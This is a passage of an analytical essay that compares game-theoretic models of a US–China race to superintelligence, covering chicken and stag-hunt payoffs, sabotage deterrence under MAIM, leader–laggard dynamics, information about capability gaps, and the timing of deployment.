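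*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) relates the trade-off to two features of a technology. If its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need to look more closely. If it is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, close inspection exposes more secrets. Nuclear technology has only the first problem, so states could accept intrusive reactor inspections, which revealed little about their other forces. Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 military technologies and found almost no agreements on those with both problems, such as drones and cyber weapons. They expect AI to have both, and conclude that efforts to control it will face insurmountable challenges.

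Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general but think superintelligence is different. A project to build it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and chips that inspectors could identify. Nothing in the economy would depend on the project until it succeeded. States could protect other secrets by keeping these data centres separate from the computers that run military AI. Katzke and Futerman also expect states to tolerate some exposure, because the alternative is so dangerous.

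The argument works best if a superintelligence project is separate from ordinary AI development. If superintelligence instead emerges from the training of a company's next commercial model, a satellite picture of a large data centre shows only that a country could be building it. Inspectors would have to find out what the computers were doing, which could reveal commercial and military secrets.

Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power it needs. Either change would make a secret project look more like ordinary civilian computing. Inspectors would catch fewer violations unless they looked more closely at more places, which would make the trade-off worse. A treaty that works while training needs enormous data centres could therefore fail later, even if neither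 government's intentions changed.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might do better to regulate how they use a technology when they cannot verify limits on the technology itself, since harmful actions are easier to observe than software. They recognise that a state could then respond only after the damage was done. That delay may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but any response to an irreversible loss of control would come too late.

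## When the race is a game of chicken

In a stag hunt, a state that expects its rival to race will race too. In chicken, it gives way. Racing alone still pays (T > R), but joining a race that the rival has already started costs more than yielding (S > P). The LessWrong and RAND models don't normally allow this, but it can happen when either state's system can ruin both, as in the earlier table of dangers. The game is then chicken if

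- pD is less than G, so a state gains by racing alone, and
- F is less than p(1 − p)D, so falling behind costs a state less than the danger it would add by joining.

Suppose that G is 30, F is 10, D is 100 and p is 20%:

| Payoff | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Racing alone (T) | 30 − 20 | 10 |
| Both hold back (R) | 0 | 0 |
| Holding back alone (S) | −10 − 20 | −30 |
| Both race (P) | −(40% − 4%) × 100 | −36 |

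A second racer raises the chance of ruin from 20% to 36%, so a state that joins the race adds 16 to its expected losses and avoids a loss of only 10. With the same G, F and D, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if p is below about 11%, chicken if p is between about 11% and 30%, and harmony over most of the range above 30%.

In such a world the prize is big enough to gamble on, second place is unpleasant but bearable, and two programmes are clearly more dangerous than one. The two conditions also require F to be smaller than G. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that the winner gains by taking from the loser, so the gain from winning equals the loss from losing. Under that assumption, this table never produces a game of chicken, whatever the level of danger. For chicken to arise, much of the prize has to be something the winner does not take from its rival, such as new medicines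 or economic growth. Two states that mainly want power over each other are more likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

### Who gives way

The game has two equilibria in which one state races and gets 10 while the other holds back and gets −30. Each state would get the same payoffs in the other's position, so the payoffs don't determine which one holds back.

There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each state races with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between its two choices. That probability is

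(T − R) / ((T − R) + (S − P)) = 10 / (10 + 6) = 62.5%.

Both states then race 39% of the time, exactly one races 47% of the time, and neither does 14% of the time. The overall chance of ruin is 23%, compared with 20% if one state is sure to yield. Each state's expected payoff is −18.75. Governments don't choose their AI policy at random, but the mixed equilibrium can also describe two governments that cannot predict each other and each think the other has a 62.5% chance of racing.

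The two states would do better to toss a coin in public and let the winner race, which would give each an average payoff of −10. If both held back, each would get 0, which is better still, but either could then gain 10 by breaking the agreement and racing.

That agreement is harder to enforce than one in a prisoner's dilemma, where a state can threaten to race if its rival does and would want to follow through. In chicken the threat is not credible, because racing in reply would leave the cheated state at −36 instead of −30. The agreement needs some other penalty, or a payment. A lone race leaves the state that yields 30 worse off and the racer only 10 better off, so both would benefit if the state that would yield paid the other between 10 and 30 to hold back. The payment could be money, trade concessions or access to technology, but it would reward whichever state looked more likely to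 race.

### Why recklessness pays

A state in this game gets its best result if its rival thinks the state is more than 62.5% likely to race, because the rival then yields. The Cold War strategist Herman Kahn described a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window while the other driver is watching. A government could do something similar by signing data centre contracts it cannot cancel, or by passing a law that forbids officials to slow the industry down. The tactic fails if the rival doesn't notice in time or has just made a similar commitment, and both states then get −36.

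Talk can serve the same purpose. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Donald Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States would keep its lead. A government in a game of chicken would benefit from saying this whatever it privately believed. A government with a dominant reason to race might benefit too, so such statements reveal little about which game a government thinks it is in.

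Sincere optimism works even better than bluster. Suppose one government puts p at 5% and the other at 20%, and each knows the other's estimate. By its own estimate, the optimistic government gets 25 by racing alone, −9.75 if both race and −15 by holding back alone, so it will race whatever the other does. The worried government knows this and holds back. If 20% is correct, the optimistic government gets 10 and the worried one gets −30. In the LessWrong model, a worried government also raced when it faced an unworried one. Here it does worse than its rival by holding back, even though its estimate was more accurate. That gives every government a reason to appear unworried, and perhaps not to look very hard for flaws in its own systems.

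Suppose a government announces that it puts p at 40%. Racing alone would then be worth −10 to it, so it will hold back whatever its rival does. A rival that still puts p at 20% can race and gain 10. In chicken, the rival prefers to race if it is more than 37.5% sure that the other side will hold back. In the earlier stag hunt, where the critical trust was 59%, the same announcement would have reassured the rival enough for it to hold back too.

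So the effect of a public warning depends on which game the listener is playing. Lifland's suggestion that the United States pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, would help in a stag hunt but could backfire in chicken. Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech. An American official who thinks the race is a stag hunt would find that encouraging, but one who thinks it is chicken might conclude that China would back down. Sharing evidence of the risk is safer than expressing fear, because if the evidence convinces both governments that p is above 30%, neither will want to race alone any more.

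### Is defeat any better than ruin?

Many people would deny that S can be above P, because they think yielding to a rival's superintelligence is as bad as being destroyed. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says the United States and China are trapped in a "suicide region", where both know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* series, Aschenbrenner writes that the free world's survival is at stake. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

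The objection holds even if defeat is less bad than ruin. In this table chicken, like harmony, is impossible once F exceeds a quarter of D, and at a p of 20%, an F above 16 is enough. Anyone who thinks the race is chicken therefore has to believe that ruin would be several times worse than defeat.

The Lowy article's second, weaker argument is that states will rationally ignore the risk of extinction because everyone shares it while only the winner gets the prize. This is Tan's result that a shared catastrophe cancels out of the decision. That result does not apply here because a state that joins the race adds to its own danger.

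Roussel and colleagues reply to the main objection with a model in which losing control of AI can be worse than subordination to a rival. They argue that a model without that option implies that an uncontrolled superintelligence is at worst as bad as living under the other state's supremacy. Partly because of this change, their model has two outcomes they do not find in the early work on AI races: a stag hunt, and a case where only the trailing state races.

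Others doubt that the loser would be dominated. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2025 China was only about six months behind the United States, that it could probably steal an American model, and that it could protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep a deterrent. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon also expects countermeasures to protect nuclear deterrents, even against superintelligence. Another Lowy Institute article notes that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

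*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers that a lead of a few months could become overwhelming once AI systems do AI research by themselves. Even if a follower can soon catch up, that makes G smaller as well as F, so the game is chicken only if the leader still gains a lot from a short lead.

How the winner would behave also matters. One commenter on the LessWrong essay thought that a victorious rival would be unlikely to wipe out the loser, and that people in charge of a superintelligence would mostly produce good futures in the long run. The commenter conceded that the winner's political enemies would probably fare worst in the short term. Those enemies include the losing government, which has to decide whether to yield, so F could be enormous for a country's leaders even if it is modest for the population.

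A state can also reduce the harm it would suffer from coming second. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prioritize avoiding disaster, for example by developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. If this lowers F in the table from 20 to 10, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to chicken, and a state no longer has to join a race that its rival has started. But the rival, knowing this, can race with less fear that the other state will race too. Resilience doesn't have this drawback if the danger is already high enough that neither state wants to race alone, and in that case it can turn a stag hunt into harmony.

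### Sabotage as a third choice

A state that cannot credibly threaten to race might threaten to wreck its rival's project instead. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, wrote in *Time* that countries that had signed a moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that this approach assumes outsiders can detect dangerous progress and stop it before anyone builds a system smarter than humans.

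Hendrycks and colleagues turned the idea into a general theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War term for nuclear deterrence. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, through anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The threat is meant to lower T.

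In the earlier chicken example, suppose an attack has a 60% chance of stopping the project before it creates any danger. If the attack succeeds, the racing state loses 10 in wrecked investment. If it fails, the state gets the usual 10 from racing alone. Racing is now worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10, or −2, so the state does better not to start.

The other state must also want to carry out the attack. If it yields, it gets −30. If it attacks, it has a 40% chance of still ending up with −30, so its expected payoff is −12. Attacking is therefore 18 better than yielding, before counting the risk of war. If war would be as bad as ruin, the state should attack as long as it thinks the chance of the attack leading to war is below 18%.

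A rival can ignore a frightened government that has no means of sabotage, but once sabotage is possible, that government is the one most likely to attack. If it puts p at 40%, it gets −50 by yielding, so the same attack is worth 30 to it and it should accept a higher risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja add that fully automated AI research would alarm even a state's allies, since a loss of control would threaten them too.

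### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone, or that states would carry it out. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND argue that a state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, and would lose little more in an attack. In the example, if the state doesn't count the wrecked investment as a loss, racing is worth 4 instead of −2, and the state may as well race. The threat deters a state only if trying and failing leaves it worse off than not trying. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, and that the threat could still steer it away from the riskiest methods. That may be true, but it is a weaker claim than that the threat would deter the state from racing.

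A state would also struggle to know when to strike. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas a state can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", their term for recursive self-improvement with no human involvement. David Abecassis of MIRI objects that this phase might last only days or weeks, too short for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. Even if they are right, the line may be hard to see from outside. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already have begun, because AI agents do so much of the coding at AI companies, and that full automation could arrive without a visible change.

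Hendrycks and Khoja do not think a precise line is essential. American generals have indicated that a cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response if it were destructive enough, without saying how destructive that is, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But the same threat counts against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a damaging cyberattack. China would have to consider that before attacking an American project. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could reject MAIM, fortify its data centres and commit in advance to massive retaliation. The two states would then be playing chicken over the sabotage, each trying to convince the other that it would not back down.

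Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, especially if officials still regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. The threat of attack may therefore be least believable early on, when an attack would be safest, and most believable when little time is left to negotiate.

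The attack might also fail. The target state can rebuild data centres, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. In the example, if an attack has only a 20% chance of success, racing is worth 6 and a 6% risk of war is enough to rule out attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that today's largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide easily underground, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. This is a fair description of current projects, but the argument, like the case for inspections, depends on training continuing to need enormous data centres. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, considers the basic threat not credible and would rely on mutual restraint and resilience instead.

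### When both sides sabotage

In MAIM, the threat of sabotage works best if nobody ever has to carry it out. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, is more pessimistic. Its first model is a prisoner's dilemma that the United States and China play only once. Economic growth would be highest if both cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other.

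The difference is that under MAIM, a state sabotages its rival only if the rival makes a bid for dominance, so the rival can avoid an attack by holding back. When both sides choose once and at the same time, neither can make its choice depend on the other's. If sabotage raises the attacker's payoff by 3 and lowers the victim's by 6, for instance, each state does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, and both end up 3 worse off than if neither had. MAIM therefore works only if each side can see what the other is doing and believes it won't be attacked if it holds back.

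Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might come from AI breakthroughs, repeated play, and preemptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition often helps states cooperate by letting them punish cheating later. The result for preemptive strikes is less surprising, since a state that expects an attack has a reason to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and take no cooperative measures. They also accept that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' work. They blame the race for these dangers and argue that agreed warnings and inspections under MAIM would reduce them.

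In Root's last model, the dangers of misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology accumulate, and the two states might then work together to keep advanced AI from spreading further. This fits the simpler games, in which a state stops wanting to race alone once the danger from its own system outweighs the prize. But if the danger has to build up first, the states may spend the early years sabotaging each other, and each would then have to negotiate with a rival that has been attacking it.

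## Leaders and laggards

When two identical states play chicken, the payoffs don't determine which one gives way, but a gap between the states can. The leader can take its time over safety and still expect to win, while the laggard may see rushing as its only chance. But the laggard may instead give up, and a leader that fears a reckless laggard may rush too.

### Four possible worlds

Roussel and colleagues built their model around such a gap. In it, each state races or pauses, and pausing still means careful development, not a halt. The model has five quantities:

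- Δ is the capability gap, the leader's advantage in computing power, research and economic strength. It is 0 when the states are equally capable.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe victory is worth 1, and a state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W.
- C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, which gives both states −C whoever built it.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the less a lead counts.
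- s is the winner's chance of keeping control, which is 1 if it paused and 0.85 if it raced.

If both states choose the same policy, the leader wins with probability L = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a paused rival has the same effect on a state's chances as an extra 0.15 of capability. State i's expected payoff against state j is

(chance that i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + (chance that j wins) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C].

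Each bracket combines a safe outcome with a loss of control. From this formula, Roussel and colleagues derive how large C must be for the leader to pause. Let B = (1 − s)/σ, with s at 0.85. If the laggard is pausing, the leader should pause too when C is above

W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − L)/(1 − s) − 1.

If the laggard is racing, the leader should still pause when C is above

sW(e^B − 1)(1 − L)/(1 − s) − 1.

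The laggard's thresholds are the same with L in place of 1 − L. Since L is at least one half, the laggard always needs to fear a loss of control at least as much as the leader does before it will pause. The four thresholds together produce four "worlds":

| World | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
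| Preemption | Both race |

Trust is a stag hunt. Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma, but also cases where the leader would pause if the laggard did and races only because the laggard won't pause.

### Evenly matched rivals

Suppose that the states are equally capable, so L is one half, and that the loser gets nothing, so W is 1. The thresholds are then the same for both states:

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
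|---|---|---|
| A joint pause is stable if C is above | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Pausing alone is best if C is above | 8.9 | 2.2 |

When σ is 0.1, the game is Preemption up to 1.6, Trust from there to 8.9, and Safe Harmony above that. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers both thresholds because racing then adds less to a state's chance of winning. A state that pauses while its rival races has a 32% chance of winning when σ is 0.2, but only 18% when σ is 0.1. Cutting the prize W from 1 to 0.7 while keeping σ at 0.1 also lowers the thresholds, to 0.8 and 5.9.

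When W is 1, C is the gap between defeat and ruin divided by the gap between victory and defeat. In the LessWrong example with G and F at 10 and D at 90, ruin is 80 points worse than defeat and defeat is 20 points worse than victory, so C is 4. Evenly matched states are then in Trust if σ is 0.1 and in Safe Harmony if σ is 0.2. Even in Trust, each state would need to be only 31% sure that its rival will pause before pausing itself, because a state that pauses alone still has some chance of winning and makes a safe outcome more likely.

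### One clear leader

Now let Δ be 0.2 and σ be 0.1, so the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states choose the same policy. With W at 1 and C at 2, the payoffs are as follows, with the leader's first:

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| **Leader races** | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

The leader does better by pausing whatever the laggard does. If the laggard pauses, the leader is very likely to win anyway, and racing would add only nine percentage points to its chances while bringing a 15% risk of losing control. If the laggard races, pausing cuts the leader's chance of winning from 88% to 62%, but if the leader does win, it wins without losing control.

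The laggard does better by racing, whether the leader races or pauses. Racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Even allowing for the danger, the laggard prefers this to a joint pause, in which it would almost certainly lose. So the leader pauses and the laggard races, an outcome called Subversion. The overall chance of losing control is then 5.7%, compared with 15% if both race.

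With this gap, both states race if C is below about 1.4. Between about 1.4 and 3.6, the outcome is Subversion. Above that, the only stable outcome is a joint pause. A gap therefore makes a joint pause harder to reach at some values of C and easier at others. When C is 2, equal states could agree to pause and keep the agreement, but these two could not. When C is 5, equal states would each need to trust the other to pause. Here the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard, knowing this, does better to pause as well.

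In the Subversion range, reassuring the laggard won't help, since it already expects the leader to pause. Evidence of danger would help if it convinced the laggard, whose threshold is more than twice the leader's. Promising the laggard a share of the prize would also help. With C at 2, the laggard would pause if a safe loser received slightly more than a third of what the winner gets. But the leader would have to keep this promise after winning, when the laggard could no longer enforce it.

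A leader that pauses uses up some of its lead, which Roussel and colleagues' model treats as fixed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a follower learns from the leader's advances as well as from its own research. In Gan's illustrative numbers, a follower six months behind takes about 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. Slowing down can make the leader's own programme safer but still raise the overall risk, by letting a racing follower catch up when both have highly capable systems. This cannot happen in Roussel and colleagues' model, where the leader chooses only once and pausing always lowers the overall risk.

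### What a "moratorium" means in the model

Roussel and colleagues present their results as support for a moratorium on superintelligence, and cite a 2025 statement by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, calling for a ban until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe. But when both states pause in the model, one of them still wins, with no risk. This could describe a ban that ends once the problem of control is solved, provided the states resume from the same relative positions, but not a ban under which nobody builds superintelligence.

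The game changes if pausing means not building. Suppose each state values a world without superintelligence at 0.5, halfway between victory and defeat. A state that breaks a joint halt is then certain to win, and it gains by doing so unless C is above about 2.3. The gap no longer affects this choice. As in the LessWrong model, a state never gains by halting alone, so Safe Harmony and Subversion disappear, leaving only games in which a joint race is stable. Roussel and colleagues' case for unilateral restraint therefore supports developing superintelligence slowly much more than it supports a ban.

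The 15% risk is also an assumption. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of researchers. The median estimate of the chance of extinction in these surveys is often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on a similarly grave catastrophe. General forecasts like these can't show how much more dangerous a racing state's system would be than a careful state's. The assumption that a careful state faces no danger is also optimistic.

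In the formula, the same 15% also determines how much faster racing is, so a higher risk makes a state less willing to pause alone. For equal states with σ at 0.1, doubling the risk of racing to 30% raises the threshold for pausing alone from 8.9 to 21. If the risk doubled but the speed advantage stayed the same, the threshold would fall to 3.1. The case for restraint therefore depends heavily on how much speed a state really gains by neglecting safety, which surveys of extinction risk don't measure.

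Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formula one state always wins, so σ measures how far luck can overcome a lead. A chance that nobody could build superintelligence would also reduce the value of racing.

They also argue that governments are moving towards the conditions for a moratorium because the perceived harm from losing control is rising. Their evidence includes the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. It also includes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, the Bletchley Declaration by 28 countries, and the safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others set up. Little of this is evidence about what Chinese leaders believe, and some American policy has since moved in the opposite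 direction. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios recalled that Vice President Vance had tried to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity". In October 2026, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at his summit with Xi, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

*The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary by the same research group, the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing. That inference is uncertain, since states may also race in the Trust world. One reader objected that China is not racing to superintelligence, and that its policy documents focus on spreading cheap models and using AI in industry. If that is right, China, usually described as the reckless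 laggard, is already holding back for reasons that have little to do with C.

### When a laggard gambles

In Roussel and colleagues' model, falling further behind never makes a state more willing to pause. But *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that a laggard sometimes waits. In its model, two states learn about a technology over time, and in each period each can deploy it or keep learning. The most powerful version a state can build is also the one it understands least. A disaster is worth −1 to each state, victory 0, and defeat −e, where e is the enmity between them. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely.

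In a simplified case, suppose a laggard is sure to lose unless it deploys now. Deploying gives it a 29% chance of winning, an 11% chance of disaster and a 60% chance of achieving nothing, in which case it loses. With enmity at 0.6, deploying is worth −0.47 and certain defeat −0.6, so the laggard deploys. With enmity at 0.2, deploying is worth −0.23 and defeat −0.2, so it waits. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, these cases correspond to a C of about 0.7 and a C of 4. The laggard also waits if its technology is too poor to give it much chance of winning.

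Whether a close race is safer depends on the laggard. If the laggard would otherwise wait, catching up increases the danger by giving it a reason to deploy. If it is hostile and capable enough to gamble, catching up can make it more careful, because it can match its old performance with a system it understands better. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a foot race. Runners who are level have little reason to cheat, and those far behind give up, but a runner who is some way behind may see a short cut as the only way to win.

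A little experimental evidence supports this. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people in a simulated race and found that players who had fallen behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead. The comparison was unplanned, however, and an accident in the game harmed only the player who took the risk.

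A capable laggard can also make the leader less careful. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the leader sometimes deploys early to win before the laggard causes a disaster. It can keep the risk modest by deploying a less advanced system than it knows how to build. The leader in Roussel and colleagues' model can't limit its risk this way, because it must accept either the full 15% risk or none.

In the draft, a small advance in safety research can increase the total danger. In one example with low enmity, the laggard stays out if deploying its most powerful version carries a risk of between about 17% and 20%. If research brings the risk just below 17%, both states deploy the most powerful versions they have at every stage, and the total danger rises sharply. Further improvements reduce it. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers might sometimes do better to withhold a small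 advance until they can offer a large one. At high enmity, states may already be deploying their most powerful versions, so even a small advance helps.

Something similar happens in Roussel and colleagues' model. With σ at 0.1 and C at 2, two equal states can sustain a joint pause when racing carries a 15% risk. If the risk falls to 5%, the threshold for a joint pause rises to 2.9, so both states race and the chance of losing control goes from zero to 5%.

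### When nobody knows the gap

All these results assume that each state knows who is ahead and by how much. AI developers make this hard to judge by keeping their newest systems to themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of competing AI companies, assumes that rivals can observe a company's internal capabilities only after a delay.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines what happens when states don't know how far ahead or behind they are. Each state has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, giving up an equal amount of performance. The payoff function is the same as Roussel and colleagues' with C set to zero, so ruin is never worse than total defeat. The model also includes decisiveness, m, which is the reciprocal of σ. When m is high, a state with a small lead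 in performance nearly always wins.

Knowing the gap can reduce the danger or increase it. If the gap is large, the state that is behind has little to gain by cutting corners and its rival can be careful, but if the two learn they are close, both cut corners. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's chance of avoiding disaster is the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, the chance of disaster is 90% for a gap of 0.09, 50% for a gap of 0.45, and zero for a gap of 0.9.

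If each state knows only its own capability, a weak state cuts corners because its rival might be weak too, and a strong state is careful because it will probably win. For one set of values that Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated, with enmity at 0.9, secrecy becomes safer than open information once m rises above 6. Roussel and colleagues' σ values of 0.2 and 0.1 correspond to m values of 5 and 10, so they fall on opposite sides of that threshold, though a positive C could move it. States that don't know even their own capability are at least as safe as those that know only their own, since they can't tell whether cutting corners would help them.

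Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, by contrast, showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite four months later. These cases show that beliefs about a gap can drive a race, but they are weaker evidence about safety, because building more missiles is different from deploying a technology before it is safe.

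The danger also grows in this model if the loser can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues make overall safety a weighted average of the two states' efforts, so when the loser's effort has more weight, the winner gets less protection from its own care and takes less of it. In the earlier table where either system could ruin both states, by contrast, a second racer added to the danger, which sometimes gave a state a reason to stay out.

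In all three models, hostility or a larger advantage to the winner makes states less careful. The models differ on close races because they are built on different assumptions about what a state gains by catching up. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, it gains a better chance of winning by cutting corners. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, it also gains knowledge that makes the same performance safer. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a close race can end with the states all pausing or all racing, and which one happens may depend on trust.

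Inspections would reveal the gap between the two states as well as any cheating. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology nears completion. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government was soon spending heavily to finish first. If AI follows the same path, openness is safest early on, while the outcome still depends largely on luck. Late inspections that find the two states almost level could lead them to speed up, unless the inspection agreement also prevents this.

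## Deploying first or waiting

In most of the games so far, a state chooses whether to race. A state that has nearly finished a powerful AI system must also decide when to deploy it. It can deploy now, or it can keep testing while the system becomes safer and risk its rival deploying first.

### Preemption games and waiting games

Economists analyse a timing game by comparing, at each date, a player's payoff from moving first with its payoff if its rival moves first. Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, use this method for companies choosing when to launch a product. In a preemption game, moving first has the higher payoff, so each player tries to move just before the other. In a waiting game, moving second has the higher payoff, so each player waits for the other to move. Steg and Thijssen (2023), in *Strategic investment with positive externalities*, trace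 the difference to the first move's effect on the rival. Players usually rush if the move harms the rival and wait if it helps the rival enough.

For AI, much depends on who suffers if the first deployment fails. Suppose that the first state to deploy gains 10 and that the second, which deploys safely later, gains 4. A failure of the first deployment costs 100, and for simplicity the states keep their gains even then. The risk of failure is 10% today and falls as safety research continues:

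| Risk of the first deployment | First state | Second state, if only the deployer suffers | Second state, if both suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 4 | −6 |
| 6% | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| 2% | 8 | 4 | 2 |

If a loss of control would harm only the state that deployed the AI, each state does better today by going second, so both wait. Once the risk drops below 6%, going first is better, and one of them deploys at about that point. If a loss of control would harm both states, the second to deploy has the same expected loss as the first but gains less. Going second is therefore 6 points worse at every level of risk, so both states rush to deploy today, when the first can expect 0 points and the second −6.

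Both states would do better to wait until the risk fell to 2%. If each was then equally likely to be first, each could expect 5. But a state that deployed slightly early, at 3%, would be sure of going first and would get 7. Its rival, expecting this, would plan to deploy at 4%, and the same reasoning repeats until both plan to deploy immediately. In a 1985 paper that Smirnov and Wait build on, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole found that companies can enter a market far too early for this reason, each trying to enter before the other until being first is worth no more than being second. Smirnov and Wait assume that no company ends up worse off than if it had never entered. That assumption fails when a catastrophe would be shared, because a state can lose everything without deploying anything.

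This reasoning fails if the states can deploy only at certain times. Suppose they can deploy only today or on one later date, when the risk will be 2%. Each expects a payoff of 5 if both wait, 0 if it deploys alone today, −3 if both deploy today and −6 if only its rival does. This is a stag hunt with a critical trust of 37.5%. If there is a series of permitted dates, waiting for the next one can be stable if the risk falls by more than 3 percentage points between dates. An agreement that allowed deployment only after widely spaced safety reviews could therefore be easier to keep than a general promise to wait, provided each side could detect a secret deployment by the other.

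### Learning from a rival's deployment

The assumption that the second state deploys safely makes the most sense if that state has watched the first one deploy. It can then see which safeguards failed and fix its own system before using it.

Suppose a loss of control harms only the state that deployed, the first state to deploy faces an 8% risk, and the second faces the same risk unless it learns something from the first. Going first is worth 2. A second state that has learned nothing would lose 4 on average by deploying, so it stays out and gets 0, and each state prefers to go first. If watching the first deployment cuts the second state's risk to 1%, going second is worth 3 and each state prefers to wait. Going first and going second are worth the same when the second state's risk is 2%. Waiting is therefore attractive when a deployment reveals a lot about the danger and the head start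 is worth little. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026) recounts how the economist Heidrun Hoppe showed in 2000 that uncertainty about a technology can turn a preemption game into a waiting game in this way, as the chance that adopting it will be profitable falls.

A state that deploys first gives its rival information and gets nothing in return. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a review of how people learn from one another's choices, notes that this can cause too much delay, because everyone would rather someone else went first. Two states might each postpone a useful and fairly safe medical AI system until the other had tried it. They could avoid this by sharing the cost of a trial.

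Learning does much less to slow a race when failures harm both states equally. It makes the second deployment safer, but both states benefit from that, so the state that deploys first is still 6 points ahead. Waiting also doesn't protect a state from the first deployment, which is the riskier one. Nobody would be left to learn from an irreversible global failure, and the failures people survive, such as those Stix and colleagues call bounded, may have different causes.

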